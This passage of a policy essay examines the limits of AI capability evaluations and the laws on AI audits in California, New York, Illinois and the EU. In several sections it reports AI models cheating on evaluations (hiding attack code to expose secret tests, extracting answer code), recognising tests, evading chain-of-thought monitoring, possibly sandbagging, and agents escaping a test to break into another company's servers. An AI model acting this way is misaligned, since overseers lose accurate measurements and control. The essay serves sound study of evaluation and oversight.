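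Some evaluators already state limits of this kind. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access, to see whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. METR said in its summary that it had not checked the model against any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessed the model's alignment.

### Why success proves more than failure

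If a model breaks into a test network, testers know that it can break into that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have lacked a tool, a clear instruction or a few more attempts. It may also have failed deliberately. Barnett and Thiergart concluded that evaluations can set a lower bound but not an upper bound on what a model can do. They think more thorough testing can't remove this limit as long as testers judge models by their behaviour.

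A model that answers 60 per cent of the questions on a cybersecurity exam will probably do about as well on other questions from the same exam, but its success rate in attacking a real company could be higher or lower. A successful result therefore sets a lower bound only on the model's ability at the tested task, and a claim about danger also requires that the task be a valid proxy for real attacks.

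When a test finds no sign of a dangerous ability, that is some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose testers think beforehand that there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has the ability, and their test would reveal it half the time. After a clean result, the chance falls to about 11 per cent. If the test would reveal the ability nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. The more sensitive the test, the more informative a clean result is. Barnett and Thiergart's strongest argument is that testers seldom know how sensitive their tests are, especially to abilities that a model might hide.

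The same asymmetry affects tests of what a model tends to do. Testers sometimes set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model appears to have a chance to do harm unnoticed. They learn something important if the model takes the chance, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or it may have recognized the test.

### Estimating the chance of missing a danger

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how sensitive tests need to be. It places every danger on a single scale, from 0 to 10 in their examples, and uses five quantities:

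- y_t is the AI system's true level of danger at time t.
- ŷ is the highest level of danger that the tests have revealed.
- y* is the threshold that testers want to detect.
- u stands for any level of danger on the scale.
- r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. A higher value means that they are more likely to reveal danger at that level.

The tests may reveal less danger than there is, but Bova and colleagues assumed that they never reveal more. The main formula gives the probability that the tests have revealed nothing above some level y:

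P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), where the integral runs from y to y_t.

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between y and the true level. The higher this total, the less likely it is that every test in that range has missed. Setting y equal to y* gives the chance of missing the threshold. If sensitivity is a constant r at every level, this chance is exp(−r × (y_t − y*)).

In Bova and colleagues' worked example, the threshold is 5 and a strong tester is four times as sensitive as a weak one. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results. When the true level reaches 10, the chance that the weak tester has missed the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8 per cent. They then supposed that both testers run out of money for new tests, so their sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The table shows the chance that the tests have not revealed the crossing.

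| True level of danger | Strong tester, consistent testing | Weak tester, consistent testing | Strong tester, little testing above 6 | Weak tester, little testing above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 61% | 14% | 61% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 22% | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 8% | 9% | 41% |

By level 10, a weak tester that keeps adding harder tests has done about as well as a strong tester that stopped at level 6. But the strong tester usually detects sooner that the danger has crossed the threshold. With consistent testing, it detects the crossing after the danger has risen another half a level on average, compared with one and a half levels for the weak tester. If the threshold lies above the point where testing drops off, each tester has more than an 80 per cent chance of missing the crossing.

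Bova and colleagues expected competition to cause this kind of drop. Developers may pay for good tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing quickly grow. The early tests keep working for a while, so everyone believes they understand the danger until the systems outgrow the tests.

The numbers are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to get. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer any sensitivity from published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. Someone could estimate sensitivity by planting known flaws and counting how many a tester finds, but this wouldn't work for the unknown abilities of a future model, which nobody can plant.

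A more serious problem is that, in the formula, every additional test reduces the chance of a miss, which is reasonable if tests fail for unrelated reasons. But suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI system recognises every test and hides its abilities. The weak tester's chance of missing the crossing at level 10 then rises from 8 to about 36 per cent, and no number of similar tests can bring it below 30 per cent.

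### METR's shortage of hard tasks

METR has had trouble making its tests hard enough for the newest models. To measure a model's time horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that the model can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, or from slightly below GPT-5.2's estimate to about eleven times it. A prediction based on that result of when a model would cross a threshold could have been far too early or far too late.

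METR can add harder tasks, but this slightly changes what it measures, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it revised its task set in January. A change in the trend after a revision may therefore be partly due to the new tasks as well as the new models.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Faisal, again citing The Information, gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

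The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. That result is reassuring about how soon AI could take over AI research, but it also means testers can't yet get the models to write the harder tests they need. Open-ended tasks also need human markers, who are slower than software and may disagree with one another.

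The models may also cheat. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model hid attack code in its intermediate submissions to expose the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

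METR found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose that in 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly 40 times, cheats 30 times and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 57 per cent if those attempts are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 per cent, so the model's horizon is shorter than eight hours by the first method and longer by the other two.

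Which of the three is correct depends on the question. Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether the model can do honest engineering work, but it is evidence that the model might be able to get past a security system. The attempts also reveal a propensity to break rules, although METR thought the wording of its prompts could affect how often the model did so.

### Models that recognise tests

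A test is less informative if the model can tell that it is a test. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. So testers can't assume that a model that recognises a test will mention it in its written reasoning.

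When a model detects that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. If it breaks into a network, it has that ability whether or not it detected that the network was fake. But if it behaves well when it detects that it is being watched, testers learn little about how it behaves at other times. Low scores on dangerous abilities are also doubtful, because the model may have deliberately performed below its ability.

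Some of OpenAI's biology test scores for GPT-6.2 Astra were slightly lower than those for GPT-6 Astra. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz thought the best explanation was that the model had detected that it was being tested and underperformed. That is possible, but testers who use different tasks often get different results, and a model can get slightly worse in one area while improving in another. The disagreement is a good reason not to take the low scores at face value, but it doesn't establish that the model was sandbagging.

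### Training to the test

A developer can make a test useless, even if the model isn't deceptive, by training the model on the test's questions. Repeatedly retraining and retesting the model, which Apollo Research hoped would help alignment research, can have the same effect indirectly. This is harder to avoid because it looks like ordinary safety work.

Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in 7 of 20 attempts. The developer trains it to refuse, using many examples from the same simulator, and the score falls to 0. The model may now refuse to attack any network, or it may have learned to refuse only when it sees the simulator's file names and layout. In the second case, a criminal with a real target will get the same help as before.

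Bova and colleagues warned that suppressing dangerous behaviour that testers can see tends to leave models with similar abilities that are harder to detect. An unchanged test can therefore become less sensitive, and scores may improve as the danger grows. This is a particular problem when a developer uses the same tests to guide training and to decide on release. A separate set of tests that the training team never sees would be more informative, at least until the developer starts changing the model in response to those results too.

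### When a clean result makes things worse

Even an accurate clean result can increase risk if people take it as proof of safety. Barnett and Thiergart called this a false sense of security. They still wanted developers to run tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, because the results are informative. But they didn't want developers to use those results to argue that a system is safe.

The damage depends on what people do after a clean result. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous. Without tests, a developer releases all 100 with close monitoring and restricted access, and each dangerous one has a 20 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, so there are 2 accidents on average. Now the developer adds a test, which catches 6 of the 10, and holds those back. If it keeps its precautions for the rest, the average falls to 0.8. But if it drops the precautions because of the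 clean results, and the chance of an accident rises to 60 per cent for each of the 4 dangerous models the test missed, the average is 2.4. That is more accidents than with no test, although the test caught the same number of dangerous models in both cases.

One protection is to base the judgement on several kinds of evidence, so that no single clean result can settle it. METR did this in its Frontier Risk Report, which covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it examined what the models could do, whether they were aligned and how well the companies monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A capability score alone could not have supported that conclusion, because it does not measure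 motive or monitoring. But outsiders may be unable to check the broader evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

None of this refutes Apollo Research's point that an imperfect test can be worth running. A smoke alarm that detects six fires in ten is better than none. For AI, the argument holds if developers act on the dangers they find and keep their other precautions after a clean result, and if testers keep adding harder tests and their tests don't all miss the same dangers.

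The argument also depends on late warnings being useful. If a developer offers a model only through its own website, it can withdraw the model when a later test reveals a danger, so a second or third chance to detect the problem is valuable. If it has published the weights, it cannot withdraw the copies people already have. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that a powerful misaligned model could cause a loss of control during training or while only the developer's own staff were using it, before anyone had run the pre-release tests.

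## What laws require of developers and auditors

Apollo Research assumed that laws would require independent audits and would require action after a concerning result. By December 2026 one American state, Illinois, had passed a law requiring the largest developers to undergo independent audits, starting in 2028. No American statute sets a test result at which a developer must hold back a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a developer withdraw a model, but it decides case by case and isn't required to act on any particular result.

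The laws differ mainly in which of three duties they impose on developers. A duty to publish requires a developer to disclose information, such as how it tests its models. A duty to be audited requires it to let an outsider check its conduct. A duty to stop requires it to delay, restrict or withdraw a model in specified circumstances.

The hypothetical developer's model broke into a simulated network in 7 of 20 attempts. Under a duty to publish, the developer would have to disclose this result but could launch the model the same day. Under a duty to be audited, an outsider would read the test records, perhaps months later, and the launch could still go ahead. The chief executive would have a legal reason to delay the launch only under a duty to stop.

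### California's duty to publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

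Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer approaches ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reducing the risk when a model reaches them, and using third parties to assess the risk. The Act doesn't prescribe a test, a threshold or a minimum amount of outside evaluation. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. If its framework promises no outside evaluation, the developer can apparently comply by stating that no third-party evaluators were involved.

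The Act's strongest requirement is that developers comply with their own frameworks. Suppose a developer's framework contains an if-then commitment to withhold any model that takes over the test network in 5 of 20 attempts. If the developer releases such a model, it breaks the law, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty.

But the developer writes the framework and can change it, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. As the text reads, a company could drop a commitment, release the model and publish the change a few weeks later. California law therefore requires a developer to stop only if its own framework commits it to stopping, and only until it changes the framework. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to write vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

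Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to bring it out, with good reason, because developers who looked hardest for deception would otherwise have the most incidents to report. An evaluator can therefore discover that a model deceives its supervisors without triggering an incident report. The finding would reach the state through other documents, such as the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers normally submit every three months.

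### How New York dropped its duty to stop

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Her objection, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

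The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with a new one that drops the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. The new article has sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure but none on audits. The maximum penalties are now a tenth of the original ones, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the original ban will never apply to anyone.

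New York may still add detail, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). That office can specify how developers must carry out their duties, but a rule that stopped releases would need a basis in the statute.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

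### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden. The bill, SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers.

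Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's law closely. Its main addition is an annual third-party audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the findings.

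The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and publication, but doesn't have to test any model. Suppose a developer's framework promises only one day of hacking tests with a basic set-up, which the invented model would have passed. If the developer runs those tests and publishes the scores, an auditor could find that it has complied.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, which a model evaluation would miss. This includes the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for the controls, and should show whether those staff can delay a launch. The auditor must also describe any material departures from the Act's requirements and recommend improvements, but the developer is free to ignore the recommendations.

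The developer must publish the report with a summary within 30 days of receiving it, after removing trade secrets and information that could endanger security. It also sends the redacted version to the state. The Act does not tie the audit to a release date, so a model launched in February 2028 might first appear in an audit report many months later. By then the company may have replaced it. An annual audit can improve how a developer makes its next decision, but it is poorly timed to change a particular launch.

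The penalties are small. A developer that skips the audit or doesn't follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the law covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even the second of their four audit levels would cost $1 million or more, so a thorough audit could cost more than the maximum first fine for not having one. Most large companies would probably still comply, because openly breaking the law would also lose them customers and goodwill, but the fine gives them little reason to pay for more than the minimum.

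The minimum standard for audits is also unclear. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These are well established in accounting, but AI evaluators say in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that no standards govern how they work with developers or what their reports include. Several organisations have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1, but the Illinois law doesn't mention it.

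Illinois may let developers comply with its law by following an equivalent federal law instead, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

### Auditors without compulsory audits

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who is fit to audit AI. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, described one of them, McNerney's SB 813, as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments of AI risk. The law requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks.

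The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop or release an AI system. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff and are independent of the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending auditors, for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

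The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). After that, only registered auditors may audit whether a company's controls meet state law. They may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months after the audit.

These laws could improve audits and would make it easier for California to require them later. They could also help Illinois, whose auditors will need standards to follow. But neither law forces a developer to accept an auditor. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on whether the companies developing the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether California should define an adequate audit. The group's report was due in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep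 AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Its advice would not bind anyone unless the state turned it into law.

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws.

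The Act lets developers use internal or external testers. NPR summarised it as recommending third-party evaluators but not requiring them. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, with two exceptions.

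One exception covers a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process. The other applies when the developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a good deal because there are few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

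Signatories also promise not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they set and apply the criteria themselves. A company can avoid this promise by not signing, as Meta did in 2025, though it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The European Commission can check a developer's judgement for itself. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

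The EU has authority that METR and other private evaluators lack, but the Commission doesn't have to use it. A developer deciding whether to delay a launch because of a problem has to guess whether officials will learn of the problem, agree that it is serious and be willing to confront a large company, possibly a foreign one.

### Promises and bills

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and NPR took it as a signal that no government regulation would follow for now. It creates no regulator to enforce it, though a company that broke its pledge might face criticism or a claim that it had misled the public.

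Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, Jefferson Public Radio reported, but the statement is not a law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law but imposes no duties while it remains a bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, supports it, and in September 2026 his Democratic colleague Ted Lieu called for a committee to vote on it.

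The table compares the instruments that had been adopted by December 2026.

| Instrument | Must the developer test the model? | Must an outsider audit or evaluate? | Who chooses the outsider? | What must follow a concerning result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | As its own framework provides | No | The developer, if it uses one | Whatever its framework promises; publication of results on release |
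| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | No | The developer, if it uses one | Similar to California; no ban on release |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | As its own framework provides | Yes, an annual audit of compliance | The developer, within conflict-of-interest rules | Whatever its framework promises; publication of results and audit reports |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, phased in by 2029 | No | No | The developer, from designated or registered auditors | Nothing |
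| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes | No, but the Commission may evaluate | The developer for its own tests; the Commission for official ones | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission may require withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice, voluntary | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | The developer | No release if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| White House Accord, voluntary | Companies pledge to monitor capabilities | Companies pledge to use one | The company | No legal consequence |

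### Does any law make release depend on a test?

Anton Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* claimed that no jurisdiction required new models to achieve specific evaluation results before release. The essay treats OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, as recent, so most of the laws described here came after it.

For dangerous capabilities, his claim still holds in the United States and the EU. None of the American statutes specifies a result that a model must achieve. From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. The statement covers the company's addresses, owners and contact details. The state can therefore penalise a developer for missing paperwork, but not for releasing a model that failed a hacking test, unless the company's own framework prohibited the release.

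The EU's powers weaken the claim but don't refute it. The Commission can remove a model from the market because of what an evaluation found, so a test can have legal consequences. But a developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model, and the AI Act sets no score that a model must reach.

China makes release depend on a test score, so it is an exception if the claim covers every kind of evaluation. Companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment, and a 2024 technical standard sets the pass marks. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse. The standard deals mostly with unlawful, discriminatory and politically sensitive content, which is easier to score than the ability to help with a cyberattack.

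### The case for binding consequences

Leicht's main argument for binding rules is that evaluations without consequences make later evaluations less useful. Developers publish worrying results and release the models anyway, so people get used to ignoring such results. If no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can point out that evaluators were worried last time too. A legal consequence would prevent this, because officials would have to decide beforehand which results matter.

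Leicht didn't think the models of the time were dangerous enough to stop, so he suggested a remedy that needs no legislation. Every evaluation should lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release" to "release without limits", and should make clear whether the worry is about this model or about where the technology is heading. That would let people check later whether the warnings had been right.

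Developers' power over evaluators is another reason for binding rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers can almost dictate terms to evaluators. He wants laws that require third-party evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, worries that companies will test models for show and argues that strong legal requirements can prevent this. A rule that makes every company delay after the same result also protects cautious developers from losing customers to rivals that would otherwise ignore that result.

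Barnett and Thiergart take the most demanding version of this position, since they would also halt development when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests.

### The case against fixing them now

Legal thresholds depend on measurements, and the measurements are poor. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as systems grow more complex.

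Chance alone would cause errors. Suppose a law barred the release of any model that succeeded in at least 5 of 20 attempts (25 per cent) on the simulated network. A model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would be barred 37 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 35 per cent would be allowed 12 per cent of the time, or 31 per cent if its developer could run the test three times and submit the lowest score. More attempts per test would reduce these errors but wouldn't correct for differences between the simulated network and real ones.

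People also disagree about what a result means. Leicht used the example of a threshold for scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. If testers prompt a model into scheming, worried observers conclude that it is dangerous, while sceptics reply that it did what the prompt encouraged. Legislators would have to settle that argument before writing the threshold.

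A legal test can also change how developers behave. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they run assessments only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. If a high score has expensive legal consequences, a developer also has more reason to put less effort into drawing out the model's capabilities, or to train the model on the test.

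These objections are strong against writing a particular test and score into a statute, but much weaker against requiring some response to a worrying result. A law could make a developer postpone a release for, say, 30 days whenever its own evaluator reports a serious concern, while a regulator reviews the evidence. Officials could correct a false alarm during the review, and the regulator could update the tests without new legislation. However, releases would often be delayed if evaluators were too cautious, and the law would have to stop developers from hiring only evaluators who never raise concerns.

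The American statutes already reflect part of this reasoning, because they let developers set their own thresholds and require them to follow whatever they write. This avoids writing immature science into law, but it also lets each company decide how strict its legal obligations will be. The EU has given that decision to a public authority, which is closer to what Apollo Research had in mind, although Apollo assumed that particular results would trigger particular measures.

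### Can an audit protect a developer in court?

Developers may also want an audit to help them defend against negligence suits. People who sue for negligence after an AI system harms them generally have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A developer that has passed an independent audit will offer it as evidence that it was careful. How much protection this gives depends on the law.

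Under an early draft of California's SB 813, the state's Attorney General would have approved private bodies to certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a model was certified at the time of an injury, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. Victims could have rebutted this presumption, but they would have started at a disadvantage against a company that held most of the evidence.

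Supporters of such a shield can argue that it gets developers to accept audits voluntarily. But it also reduces what developers lose when an audit misses something. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident and that victims would win 60 per cent of the time. Its expected payout is 1.2 per cent of the damage. If an audit lowers the chance of an accident to 1.5 per cent, and the presumption lowers the victims' chance of winning to 20 per cent, the expected payout falls by three-quarters, to 0.3 per cent, while the chance of an accident falls by only one-quarter. A lenient auditor would be worth almost as much to the company as a strict one, because either could supply the certificate.

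The final version of SB 813 dropped the presumption. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one. The wording applies whether or not the developer passed the audit, so a critical report could count against the company.

Illinois gives developers no special protection either. Its Act doesn't let victims sue over violations of the Act, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Its audit reports may even help victims, since each one has to describe material failures and recommend improvements. A developer that ignored a recommendation and then caused the harm it was meant to prevent would have trouble claiming that it had been careful. This gives developers a reason to follow the auditor's advice, which the Act doesn't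 require, but also a reason to prefer an auditor who puts as little as possible in writing.

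## Who selects, pays and informs the evaluator

Under most current arrangements, the developer chooses its evaluator, decides what the evaluator can see and has some say over what the evaluator publishes. Sometimes the developer also pays the evaluator. Each gives the developer a way to influence the finding, even if everyone involved is honest.

In the invented case, the evaluator needed a week of elicitation to raise the model's score from 2 to 7 successes in 20. The developer could have avoided that score by selecting a firm that only uses a basic set-up. If the developer was paying, an evaluator who hoped for another contract might have called 7 out of 20 "close to the threshold", which is true but sounds milder than "above" it. With three days of access instead of three weeks, the evaluator would have had no time for elicitation. A developer that granted ample access could still have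 refused permission to publish the scores.

Closing one of these four channels does not close the others. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR helped investigate and took no payment from OpenAI, according to CNBC (2026), but it depended on OpenAI for records of what the agents had done.

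### Choosing the auditor

Apollo Research expected audits to get worse if developers choose their auditors, because auditors then have to compete for developers' business. A strict audit takes longer, needs more access and is more likely to delay a launch, so a developer that hires a lenient firm saves money on the audit and is less likely to lose money to a delay. Strict firms then lose work and have to relax their methods or leave the market.

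Suppose five honest firms have a 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 per cent chance, respectively, of detecting a particular flaw. If someone other than the developer assigned one of them at random, the chance of detection would be 70 per cent. A developer that knows the firms' reputations and wants a clean report can lower it to 50 per cent by choosing the last firm. Developers choosing this way give the best firm a commercial reason to run fewer tests.

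Apollo Research wanted developers not to choose their own auditors, which in practice means a regulator would choose them. An auditor whose next job comes from a regulator gains nothing by pleasing the company it is auditing. But the regulator has to be able to recognise a good auditor and make developers give it access. The Illinois law lets developers choose their auditors.

Brundage and colleagues proposed some smaller steps. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People who move between auditors and developers would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Mikita Balesni made such a move. He was at Apollo Research when he worked with Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues on *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, and he later joined OpenAI.

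Competition for a good reputation can instead push developers toward strict evaluators. METR found that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about how people used the model. Anthropic still gave METR its deepest level of access that October. A developer under heavy public suspicion may want a strict evaluator because people would not believe a lenient one. That incentive is likely to weaken when the public pays less attention or the developer has something worse to hide.

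### Who pays

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC put its contributions for all of 2024 at $13.6 million.

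METR does accept free use of developers' models, in amounts it calls significant. A developer could withdraw this after a hostile report, though METR has $71 million in commitments and could presumably pay for a good deal of model use. Philanthropic funding may also introduce bias, since donors who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming findings.

Independence is expensive partly because of salaries. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, said that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models. To judge those arguments, METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, and pay them accordingly. It still has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC.

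Few evaluators could raise that much from donors. Anthropic is directly paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour. It said the importance and urgency of the work justified this, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. The arrangement is an exception to Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators, which include financial independence. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked the question that any paid auditor faces after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of one client, but the team at Faculty would still have a reason to want the contract renewed.

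*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed that developers pay into a common fund. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies of 2025 were spending $19 billion to $100 billion each, so their contributions would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Two contributions at the top of that range would together exceed all the commitments METR announced in August 2026.

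Most importantly, the fund would select the assessors as well as pay them, so they would have no reason to please the company they assess. The fund would also rotate assessors after a set period so that they didn't grow too close to the company. Researchers have tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Koivula and Tlaie wanted an independent non-profit to run the fund, but they suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial money. The plan is weak if contributions are voluntary, because a company that dislikes the fund's assessors can stop paying. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Neither arrangement would give assessors access to a developer without a separate duty to grant it.

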